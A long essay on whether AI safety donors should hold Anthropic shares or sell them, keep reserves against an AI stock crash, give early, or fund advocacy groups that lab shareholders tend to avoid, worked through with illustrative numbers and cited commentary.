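The post with the 7% estimate, which also advises shareholders to sell, guesses that AI companies now make up 4% of the world's wealth and will make up 60% by the time AI far surpasses human abilities. The average AI investment would then grow 15-fold as a fraction of the world's wealth. Anthropic would grow from just under 0.3% of the world's wealth to 13%, but new shares would halve each existing holder's stake, so an existing share would grow about 22-fold.

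On those guesses, Anthropic would beat the average AI investment, so the case for better returns elsewhere depended on leverage and on picking better investments than average. But Anthropic's share price has more than doubled since the May 2026 funding round. If 13% is still the right guess for the end point, an existing share would now grow only about 10-fold, less than the average AI investment. Someone who wants to keep Anthropic shares for their returns now needs to expect even more from the company than this very optimistic writer did in the spring.

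#### The discount for risk

One reader thought the comparison should account for Anthropic's risk. No company has ever grown so large so quickly, so the reader had to guess. Large companies are usually safer than small ones, but fast-growing companies are usually riskier than slow ones. The reader guessed that Anthropic is about twice as risky as a typical company worth over $100 billion, which is about twice as risky as the whole stock market. That would make Anthropic three to five times as risky as a broad index fund, and two to three times as risky as an AI or chip fund.

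The reader would therefore divide Anthropic's expected return by between two and five before comparing it with other investments. Like Dickens, the reader assumed that the investor could borrow to invest more in the less risky option until the risks were equal. For example, if Anthropic were 2.5 times as risky as an AI fund and likely to earn 40 percentage points a year more than the cost of borrowing, the fund would be as good an investment if it were likely to earn 16 points more than that cost.

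There is good reason to think the shares are risky. In the nine days to 4 December their price rose by 71% from its lowest point. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Jack Lewars, 2026) cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most of them earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government debt, the most common result was a complete loss, and 4% of the companies accounted for all of the market's net gain. Anthropic is already among the world's most valuable companies, so a complete loss is much less likely for it than for the typical company in the study. But the study does show that a single company is rarely a better investment than the market.

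The division is harder to justify for a donor who can't or shouldn't borrow. Someone who borrowed enough to invest 2.5 times her own money in an AI fund would lose everything if the fund fell by 40%. If it fell as much as Nvidia did in November 2026, she would lose 64%. Lewars reports that chip and AI hardware companies had already lost more than $1 trillion in value that July. For most donors, overexposure is a better reason to sell than the hope of matching Anthropic's returns with borrowed money.

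#### How much money other investments can take

Another reader, replying to the 7% post, objected that people with hundreds of billions of dollars can't all earn unusually high returns. The best investments may not have room for that much money. Even if AI companies came to own 60% of the world's wealth, some of the gain would go to new private companies that outsiders couldn't buy into until much later.

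This objection holds for hedge funds. To reach the one-sixth in the illustration, the field would have to move about $64 billion, more than six times what Value Aligned manages. But the objection barely weakens the second reason for selling, which requires only other AI investments with ordinary returns. Investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's listing alone, so the large listed AI and chip companies could together absorb $64 billion over a year or so.

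The market is large enough for a donor with $1 million. She can buy shares in any listed company, though private funds may not accept her. If she owns no Anthropic shares, the overexposure argument is a reason not to buy any.

### Whether buying AI shares speeds up AI

Some people object to AI investments of any kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that investing in AI "if anything" accelerates the problem, and he called doing so to give more later "a really bad bet". *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the passage.

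One critic of the proposal thought its suggested alternatives were much worse for the world than holding Anthropic shares. Someone replied that the alternatives were worse than an index fund, but asked why they would be worse than Anthropic. Another participant thought buying listed shares had very little effect. The critic agreed, and so saw no harm in keeping Anthropic shares, but believed that Aschenbrenner's fund probably did speed up progress, for example in chip design.

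If each dollar invested adds three cents to a company's size, the figure cited earlier, moving $64 billion into other AI companies would add about $1.9 billion to their size. That is 0.2% of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing power. Selling the Anthropic shares would shrink Anthropic by roughly the same amount, so the swap would change the total invested in AI very little.

The proposal would, however, move some support from Anthropic to its rivals and their suppliers. A donor who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of the leading companies might regret that, and could leave its direct competitors out of the basket.

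The critic's distinction matters more for money that companies receive directly, as with Tallinn's first investment in Anthropic. A fund that gives a new chip company the cash to hire engineers can make a real difference to the pace of AI. A donor who wants to avoid speeding up AI should ask a fund how much of its money goes to companies raising new capital. A person with $1 million in listed shares has little reason to worry about this, since three cents on the dollar comes to $30,000.

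### Whether AI shares bias the people who own them

The participant who thought listed shares had little effect on the world worried more about their effect on the owner. Someone with AI shares has a reason to hope for an AI boom and to play down the risk.

A commenter on *AI stocks could crash*, another post on the same forum, made the point by listing things an investor might say and the motive behind each. One imagined investor expects powerful AI only in the 2030s, because that is when he expects to be rich. Another would support a pause in AI development if it were possible and he could first sell his Anthropic shares for ten times their current price. Someone suggested in reply that the investor hold the shares through a donor-advised fund or a private foundation, so that he can't spend the gains on himself.

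That removes the personal motive but leaves the charitable one. In a discussion of colleagues' shares, an Anthropic employee argued that their own shares added almost nothing to the temptation to favor the company, because other staff held far more and would donate it to similar causes. Anyone who shared those causes already had "99%" as much reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even without owning shares. The employee also said they had never noticed this affecting their advice to the company on decisions that would cost it money. That is weak evidence, since people often don't notice their own biases.

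Another participant was more worried, because an employee who favours safety over profit in a major decision, such as dropping out of the race to build more powerful AI, could lose a great deal of money. The temptation to choose profit is greatest for Anthropic's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence.

The same problem can affect people who own no shares. A commenter on the effective altruist movement's ties to Anthropic warned that people who expect Anthropic's staff to fund their work might criticise the company too gently and OpenAI too harshly, or shape policy proposals to suit Anthropic. Selling the shares would weaken that incentive, because the movement's money would no longer depend on Anthropic's success.

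Donors who moved the proceeds into other AI shares would still have a bias toward the industry. Donors with shares across the whole industry would have no financial reason to favour Anthropic, but they would still gain from a boom and lose from strict regulation. Only investments unconnected with AI would remove this bias. The proposal's numerical comparison of returns leaves out this drawback, which matters most for people who advise governments, test models or choose grants. A donor with $1 million and no such role mainly risks misleading herself, for example by underestimating the danger from AI and waiting too long to give.

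## Proposals to save for an AI share crash or to give before the new money arrives

Donors who swap Anthropic shares for other AI shares still need the AI boom to last. One more donor can offset that by keeping money in assets that should hold their value if AI shares crash, then giving it to safety groups when their usual donors are poorer. Or she can give the money away now, before Anthropic's shareholders give the field much more.

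### What a crash would do to safety groups

In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd pointed out that the wealth of many safety donors moves with AI shares, and that Nvidia lost 60% of its value in 2022. He expected a crash to come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were falling too, so donors might lose half their capital at once. Some projects would lose their funding. People who had warned about AI might look as if they had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass.

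A crash might also mean that AI was advancing more slowly and posed less danger. But Todd said that a 50% fall in AI shares would add perhaps a couple of years to his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, and would hardly change his view of how much safety work is needed. If he is right, a crash could reduce the field's money much more than the need for it, and a reserve would then be very useful.

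In a reply, Ebenezer Dukakis went further and argued that donors who think AI will probably go badly should plan for the scenarios where it could still go well, such as a crash that allows more time. Those donors would want investments that rise when AI shares fall.

Another reader, Greg Colbourn, told safety donors to "Divest!" Todd answered that this would be expensive. He thought that if powerful AI arrived, AI companies might grow from 5% of the stock market to more than half. Their shares would then beat the market about tenfold, and a donor who owned only non-AI shares would miss 95% of the gains. Colbourn replied that there might be only months left to spend the gains.

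Todd's figure also measures dollars rather than what they achieve. If other safety donors' money had also grown tenfold relative to the market, and η were 1, each dollar would achieve a tenth as much, unless the need had grown too. The AI shares would then have no advantage over an index fund. Todd's better objection to divesting was that most other investments would fall in the same crash.

### Why a crash is not the same as slow AI progress

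The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a partial test of these proposals. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the S&P 500 fell 11.6% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). By 25 November, an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026).

Most of the causes CNA listed had little to do with what AI could do. AI companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres, inflation had risen, the American government had proposed new tariffs, and the Democrats had won midterm elections and promised more regulation. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes the investment manager Dan Niles, who also blamed a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Their combined revenue grew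 by 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third.

The bad news on 4 December is harder to interpret. OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* relayed a report that attributed much of the slowdown to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, the company's latest model. That could mean that progress was slowing or that customers preferred a rival's model.

A crash can slow AI later by cutting off the money. An investment executive quoted in Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* said that AI companies and their suppliers plan to spend about $5 trillion on infrastructure by 2030. Much of that depends on lenders, and by late November the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18%. But one reader of Todd's post suggested that a crash could make the race between AI companies worse, because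 a company short of money may feel unable to slow down.

Anthropic's shares took a different path from the chip companies'. They fell 36% from their first-day high of $115.10 to their low on 25 November, then reached a record high eight days later. A donor who had kept a reserve for an AI crash and gave it away that week would have funded groups whose main future donors were about to be richer than ever.

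A better signal is safety groups losing grants, though that might not happen even in a severe crash. In the earlier illustration, the field would still have about $20 billion if AI disappointed, and Good Ventures doubled its payouts in the year Meta's shares halved. But donors who have just lost most of their fortune may put off giving until prices recover, and a crash in 2027 could come just as Anthropic's staff become free to give.

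### What to hold in reserve

| Asset | What it costs | What it pays in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or short-term government debt | The higher return that shares usually earn | Keeps its value in dollars, but not against inflation |
| Ten-year government bonds | The same, plus the risk that interest rates rise | A gain if the crash brings a recession, a loss if high interest rates cause it |
| Non-AI shares | Most of the gains if AI booms | Usually a loss, though smaller than on AI shares |
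| Put options | The whole price, if there is no crash | Nothing until shares fall far enough, then many times the price |

Cash is the simplest reserve. American inflation was 3.8% according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). At that rate, cash that earned no interest would lose about 7% of its buying power in two years.

Ten-year government bonds paid 5.01% on 4 December. Their price rose slightly that day because weak employment figures made investors less worried about rising interest rates. But it would fall by about 7% if the rate on new bonds rose by one percentage point. A donor who might need the money within two years can avoid most of this risk by buying bonds that mature by then.

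Ordinary index funds are a poor reserve because they own so many AI shares. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026), the S&P 500 fell by 1.5% on 4 December, although more of its companies rose than fell. One of Todd's readers suggested instead funds that put the same amount of money into each company, funds of smaller companies, and funds that leave out technology companies or American shares.

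The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026) reported that gold, a traditional haven, fell 4.3% to its lowest price in more than a year on 20 November, one of the worst days for AI shares. Bitcoin reached a two-year low the next day. Tallinn's past giving depended on cryptocurrency prices, so a reserve in cryptocurrency could lose value when one of the field's main donors has less to give.

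A put option lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value when the share falls. Readers discussing Todd's post in May 2024 looked at a $13 option to sell an Nvidia share for $450, about half its price at the time, until June 2025. If Nvidia had fallen by 60%, to about $360, the option would have paid $90, about seven times its cost.

The option would have paid nothing if Nvidia had fallen by exactly half. One reader, Charles Dillon, calculated that traders gave it about a 5% chance of paying anything, with an average payout of $260 when it did. They were pricing it as insurance against a very deep crash. A similar option would not have paid out after the 47.5% fall in autumn 2026, although its owner could probably have sold it at a profit while investors were frightened.

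A donor would also need to insure against a fall in the right shares. Options on Nvidia could pay out while Anthropic was at a record high and the field had plenty of money. Options on Anthropic were due to start trading on 23 November 2026 and match the field's holdings much better, but shares that can fall by a third in a week are expensive to insure.

Todd suggested several assets that might do well in an AI boom and still protect against a crash, including mining companies, electricity producers and land. He warned that they would fall in a recession, and that someone would need to invest billions in them to change the field's overall position much. The need for billions matters less for one more donor, who only needs her own money to be available when a group asks for it.

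### Whether money must be in place before a crash

The LessWrong post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* proposes spending the money before the crash, on groups outside the AI safety field that would form a movement to restrict AI companies. Others who make this argument expect a crash to leave AI executives distracted and politically weaker, but only briefly. They argue that new groups could not hire staff and build support quickly enough, so money held back until after the crash would arrive too late.

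Todd expects a crash to make regulation harder, because the urgency would be gone. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that campaigners who wanted AI companies to fail would hardly be embarrassed if that happened. Todd partly agreed, but thought these campaigners could look silly too if the companies failed for other reasons, such as AI taking longer than expected to become profitable.

How useful a reserve would be depends on what causes the crash. In November 2026 investors sold AI shares partly because they expected more regulation. If that happened again, policy groups would have their best opportunity just as shareholders were losing money, so a reserve for these groups could be very useful. After a crash caused by weak sales, politicians might lose interest in AI, and the same money would then achieve less.

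### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025 a donor who usually gives away half his income explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why he might use savings to give more that year. He wrote that many Anthropic employees shared his outlook and might soon have billions to donate. The groups he wanted to support might then find it easier to raise money than to hire people and expand.

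He gave an example of a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's budget if he gives it this year but only 1% if he gives it next year.

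That $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next if η = 1, and about three times as much if η = 0.5.

A prediction market at the time put Anthropic's listing around June 2027, but the company listed seven months earlier. One reader doubted that giving connected with effective altruism would increase tenfold, because it was about $900 million a year and $9 billion would have been 3% of Anthropic's value. At the price of 4 December 2026, $9 billion was 0.4%. The same reader thought big funders should already have shifted money from later years to earlier ones, until a dollar did equal good in each. Coefficient then more than doubled its spending in 2026, which suggests big funders had not finished shifting money.

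Another post, written before the listing, made a similar case to people who owned shares in leading AI companies. It advised those who planned to donate to sell most of the shares they meant to give, and to donate the money at once. Besides the expected flood of new money, it gave these reasons:

- Groups that get money early can train people and build relationships with officials, which lets them use later money well.
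- The cost of influencing policy will rise, because opponents of regulation also get richer when AI companies do. The post put safety groups' spending on influencing American policy at about $10 million a year, while industry figures had announced more than $100 million against regulation.
- If AI shares rise very fast, powerful AI is probably close, and donors will wish they had spent the money sooner.

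The post also warned against putting the money into a donor-advised fund unless the donor was sure she wanted to support only charities, which can do little lobbying. One reader had put much of their wealth into such a fund and regretted it a year later because they thought the best opportunities were elsewhere.

That reader took it as a reason to wait, since a donor will know more in a year, and gave an example with made-up numbers. Suppose $1 for a project now does as much good as $1.70 for the same project next year. A donor who waits may find a better project, so she needs only $1.40 next year to do as much good. She should wait if she expects to earn more than 40% on her money. Others answered that donors learn mostly by funding projects and seeing what happens.

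### Reasons to doubt the flood

The new money may not come. Most of the founders' and investors' shares remain locked up, and the founders' pledges are not binding. In a comment on the December 2025 post, one sceptic wrote that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. Another reader expected donors to spread their gifts over many years because of limits on tax deductions. Some readers of the post about selling shares recalled predictions that donations would surge after a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. One said the surge had never really arrived, though another said the collapse of FTX had hidden the growth.

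Giving early can be better even when there is a lot of doubt about whether the new money will arrive. In the example with $1 million this year, suppose that next year the charity gets either $10 million or $1 million again. If η is 1 and savings earn nothing, giving everything now is better when the chance of the $10 million is above about 10%. If savings earn 20%, the chance must be above about 26%.

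The staff may also fund other things. A charity they never support won't get its $10 million, so giving to it next year would be almost as useful as giving now. The argument for hurrying therefore applies mainly to groups the new donors are likely to favour.

Finally, the shares may grow faster than the field's spending. The Anthropic shares that staff sold in April 2026 were worth almost five times as much by 4 December. If one estimate is right that safety giving grew by about 60% a year, a donor who kept her shares can now do more good than one who sold and gave in April. But this is clear only in hindsight, and the first donor may still be unable to give most of her shares away.

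### $100,000 in a boom and in a crash

The following comparison uses invented numbers to see what the choice depends on. The donor has $100,000 and can give it now, hold it in AI shares for two years, or hold it in government debt for two years. A boom and a crash are equally likely. The other assumptions are:

- AI shares double in the boom and lose 60% in the crash. Government debt earns 5% a year, so $100,000 becomes about $110,000 either way.
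- Other donors give $1.6 billion to safety this year. In two years they give $4.1 billion in the boom and $800 million in the crash.
- The need is 1.5 times today's level in the boom and 0.75 times in the crash, for a need ratio of 2.
- η is 1.

In the boom, a dollar given in two years then achieves 59% as much as a dollar given today, and in the crash it achieves 1.5 times as much. The table converts each result into the amount that would do the same good if given today.

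| | Boom | Crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give now | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Hold AI shares | $117,000 | $60,000 | $89,000 |
| Hold government debt | $64,000 | $165,000 | $115,000 |

The reserve does best, but only because other donors halve their giving in the crash. If they kept giving $1.6 billion, the reserve would be worth $82,000 in the crash and about $73,000 on average, almost the same as the AI shares. Giving now would then be clearly better than either.

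The reserve beats giving now only if the chance of a crash is above about 35%. Todd estimated in 2024 that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year, and Dillon's reading of the option prices gave a lower figure. A crash that also halved safety giving would be less likely still. If the chance were 20%, the reserve would be worth about $85,000 on average.

Holding AI shares would match giving now only if they rose 2.4-fold in the boom, or 2.9-fold if other donors didn't cut their giving in the crash. A donor who expects such gains, as some shareholders do, can reasonably keep the shares.

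If the boom brought a tenfold rise in safety giving, as in the December 2025 example, the reserve would fall to $91,000 on average and the AI shares to $45,000. The comparison also assumes that money given today does the same good in both worlds. If early grants help groups grow and use later money better, giving now would look even better, especially in the boom.

A donor worried about a crash could give most of her money now to a group she trusts and ask it to keep a year's salaries in the bank. That protects the group's staff if other donors pull back, and she doesn't have to judge when the crash has come.

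## Donors who fund work that lab shareholders avoid

The case for holding less AI stock than other AI safety funders do assumes that their money can replace one's own. But a billion dollars for research into how AI models work does nothing for a group that campaigns to stop companies building them. If shareholders of the leading AI companies never support that group, it gets none of the money they make if AI advances fast, and a dollar from anyone else helps it as much as it would have without their gains.

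### What lab money has paid for so far

Most charitable gifts by Anthropic staff are too recent for anyone to know where the money will end up, so the evidence consists of predictions, political donations and grants by early investors.

In March 2026 Transformer expected Anthropic money to fund work that makes the company look responsible, such as technical safety research, practical proposals for governing AI, and tests that feed into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. It expected little to go to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, or to MIRI, a research institute that also wants one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the policy, had argued for helping companies do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". A donor who agrees with him has no reason to fund a campaign to slow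 AI companies.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, and there is a more ordinary explanation for some of the refusals. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and can do very little for lobbying. Elmore herself told forum readers in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common sources of charitable money exclude political organisations like hers.

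Anthropic's matching scheme adds to the effect if it covers only gifts to charities, as the press describes it. If an early employee gives $1 million of shares to a charity, the charity gets $4 million with the match. An advocacy group that isn't a charity would get only the $1 million, though she would still avoid tax on the gain. To support a candidate, she has to sell shares and pay the tax, and she can give at most $7,000.

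If she decides in 2028 that a pause is urgent, she still can't use the shares in her charitable account to pay for an election campaign. Charities may argue for a pause in public, as MIRI does, because the law limits their spending on lobbying and elections much more than their spending on criticism.

Some staff have given to politics anyway. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political committee that backs candidates who support AI safeguards, and five of his employees gave it a total of $2.2 million. Another employee gave $790,000 to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Dozens more gave a total of about $450,000 directly to Bores and to Scott Wiener, a California candidate with similar views. These gifts total $4.4 million. The shares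 that staff gave to charity in August 2026 alone, including the match, were worth at least 600 times as much.

The staff were funding support for laws that require transparency from AI developers, which Anthropic itself wants. Bores backed a state law that makes the leading labs report on safety. None of the gifts went to a campaign for a pause. Bores lost his primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

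Anthropic's own $40 million for Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to Public First, is more restricted than it first appeared. Many news outlets, including Transformer, assumed the first $20 million would help elect candidates. Anthropic then told Transformer that it had ruled this out for federal races (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). When it gave the second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

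Direct gifts to candidates are unusual because the law caps them at $3,500 per person for each election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such gifts from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, and the median gift was the maximum. An employee whose shares have risen tenfold can't give a candidate any more than before. So how crowded this kind of giving becomes depends on the number of donors, and hardly at all on Anthropic's share price.

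### Whether shareholders will want the same things

The sceptic who expected lab money to fund research that AI companies would do anyway based this partly on shareholders' self-interest. He also thought they were much more optimistic than he was that researchers could make advanced AI safe without stopping first, so they would see little point in paying for a pause. Someone objected that Anthropic's leaders would prefer AI to advance a little more slowly. The sceptic accepted that he had overstated their enthusiasm for speed, but still didn't expect them to fund a pause.

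A forum post from spring 2026 argued that donors who share an employer will converge on what they fund. Anthropic's staff hear the same information, have many of the same friends, own the same shares and consult the same advisers. Even if nobody tells them to avoid the company's critics, thousands of separate choices could have that result. The post compared this with drug companies paying for doctors' training, which tends to favour their products even when nobody lies. A reader added that the convergence starts at hiring, since Anthropic attracts people who already agree with its approach. The writer acknowledged that staff hold varied views and that some might fund groups seeking a pause.

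OpenAI is a partial counter-example. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two networks of political committees, one of which spent $6 million opposing Bores. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000, and two others gave $205,000 to a committee that supported him. These employees sided with Anthropic's staff rather than their own president, which suggests that a shared outlook, often from effective altruism, matters more than a shared employer. Convergence therefore remains a concern, because the same few causes could attract money from both companies.

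The founders' public statements are mixed on slowing AI development. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan signed a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society might need the option to gain time to deal with the risks. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson quotes Anthropic's reservation that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". The founders could well fund research on how countries might check that a slowdown was real, but they are much less likely to support a campaign to make Anthropic stop on its own.

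The campaigners have also distanced themselves from Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Such critics will find it harder to raise money from Anthropic's shareholders, and some won't want to try.

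### A shareholder who funds critics

Tallinn is the best evidence against the idea that lab shareholders avoid this work. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The table shows some grants from his 2025 round, as listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Group | What it does | Total recommended | Part that depends on other donors |
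|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Argues for a halt to the most advanced AI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies for AI safety laws | $772,000 | None |
| METR | Tests what AI models can do on their own | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | Tracks what AI companies do about safety | $371,000 | None |
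| OAISIS | Helps whistleblowers at AI companies | $251,000 | None |

These six received $4.7 million, or 14% of the round, though more than half of that was in matching pledges. PauseAI US says it has also received money from the fund. Nearly all of MIRI's grant came from the recommendations of three of the twelve evaluators, so a different panel might have given it very little. Tallinn's fund is also small. In the bulletin's forecast for 2026, it gives about $30 million of the roughly $1.8 billion from all listed funders, while Coefficient, the adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation account for $1.6 billion.

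Groups that test or monitor AI are already getting more from this kind of donor. Palisade's awards from the fund rose by 63% between 2025 and 2026, including Moskovitz's gift. METR's awards could be four times as large if other donors claim the whole match. The research group Epoch AI lists $26 million from Coefficient in 2026 on its *Support us* page, after a grant of $8.5 million in April 2025. So someone who funds independent testing can't assume that rich shareholders will avoid funding it.

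### Groups that refuse lab money

Some watchdogs refuse part of this money. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, turns down gifts from employees of the leading labs. Epoch AI accepts money from the labs themselves. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from lab staff when Transformer asked in March 2026.

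Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that this is difficult because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

A group could lose credibility even if it never softened a finding. A commenter on the movement's ties to Anthropic thought a reasonable policymaker would discount proposals from people whose funders stand to gain from them. The group would then have to prove that money hadn't influenced its advice, which is hard in such a technical field, and a rival like OpenAI would have good reason to point out the conflict of interest.

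This makes a donation from someone without lab ties more useful, because it can fund work that most lab money can't. It also gives that person a reason to be careful about buying AI shares. METR's policy evidently doesn't exclude investors, since it accepts Tallinn's money, but a critic of Anthropic would be in a weak position if her main supporter's gifts came from Anthropic shares. Holding a broad AI fund would be less awkward.

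Other funders whose budgets don't depend on Anthropic's share price could also help keep these groups independent. The British government pays for its own AI Security Institute, and the Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations have begun to fund work on AI safety and governance. The labs have a joint fund for safety research and independent tests, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at just over $10 million, including gifts from Tallinn and several foundations.

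### The rule for one area

The formula for the value of a dollar in each world still works if G is the funding of the donor's own area. The value of a fast-world dollar, in slow-world dollars, becomes

need ratio ÷ (the area's funding ratio)^η

Suppose the need ratio is 2 and the area, perhaps the campaign for a pause, has the same funding in both worlds. The funding ratio is then 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so a fast-world dollar is worth two slow-world dollars whatever η is, and the donor should favour the fast world.

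The next table uses the first example's investments, which have the same average return. AI shares turn $1 into $1.80 in the fast world or $0.20 in the slow one, while the alternative stays at $1. The need ratio is 2 and η is 1.

| Area's funding in the fast world | Value of a fast-world dollar | Good done by $1 in AI shares | Good done by $1 in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the slow world | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
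| Twice as much | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five times as much | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.7 |

This is close to Roth Tran's tobacco example, in which the foundation is the only one fighting the harm. It also reverses the comparison of ways to use $100,000. If the area's funding stays at today's level in both the boom and the crash, and nothing else changes, AI shares are worth $165,000 on average instead of $89,000, compared with $124,000 for government debt and still $100,000 for giving now. The advantage of waiting would shrink if early grants helped a young movement grow, or if the decision the movement wanted to influence came within the two years.

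The result depends on shareholders continuing to give the area almost nothing. Suppose the area has $50 million in both worlds, and the whole field has $5 billion in the fast world and $1 billion in the slow one. If donors gave the area 1.25% of the extra $4 billion, its funding would double in the fast world and the case for AI shares would be gone. A tenth of 1% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged would be $112 million at the listing price. If two or three of them changed their minds about a pause, that would be enough to crowd this area heavily.

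Opponents' spending also affects how much a donation achieves. Suppose a campaign's chance of winning a law equals its share of everything that both sides spend. The campaign spends $50 million in both worlds, while its opponents spend $100 million in the slow world and $500 million in the fast one. An extra dollar then raises the campaign's chance 37% as much in the fast world as in the slow one. With a need ratio of 2, a fast-world dollar is worth 0.74 slow-world dollars, so the donor should avoid AI shares even though nobody on her own side has become richer. If the opponents only doubled their spending, a fast-world dollar would be worth 1.44 slow-world dollars and she should still buy them. Brockman's gifts suggest that lab wealth will fund some of this opposition.

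This applies less to work with no direct opponent, such as helping whistleblowers. The case for owning AI shares is therefore strongest for donors who fund work that shareholders avoid, that can use money quickly, and that opponents can't simply outspend.

### What the records of 2027 could show

Many of the staff will be able to give much more from the spring of 2027, so that year's records will provide a better test than any available now. A fair test would require choosing the groups beforehand, for example PauseAI US, MIRI, AI Lab Watch and OAISIS, and comparing the growth in their income with the field's. If the field's income doubled and theirs rose by a tenth, a donor to those groups could mostly ignore the field's wealth. If both doubled, she would face the same crowding as other donors.

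Several public records would help:

- Federal election filings name donors and their employers once someone has given $200. They would show whether Anthropic's staff had begun to support candidates who want a pause, or only those who want reporting rules.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists who paid for each grant. A large gift from Moskovitz to MIRI would be a sign that the area was no longer neglected.
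- Coefficient publishes many of its grants, but not all, so a group's absence from the list proves little.
- Recipients' own lists, like Epoch AI's, can show how much of their money comes from lab shareholders and their advisers.

The spring 2026 post made predictions that these records could check over five years. It predicted that Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, that groups recommending binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than average, and that METR would grow more slowly than testing groups closer to Anthropic. The last prediction is a poor test, because METR could grow slowly simply by refusing gifts.

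The largest gap will be the staff's charitable accounts. The charities that manage them file tax returns showing which groups received money, but not which account holder recommended each grant. The returns for 2027 won't appear until 2028. Advocacy groups can reveal even less. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action declines to discuss its donors. Anthropic's staff could therefore give it large sums in 2027 without anyone outside knowing.
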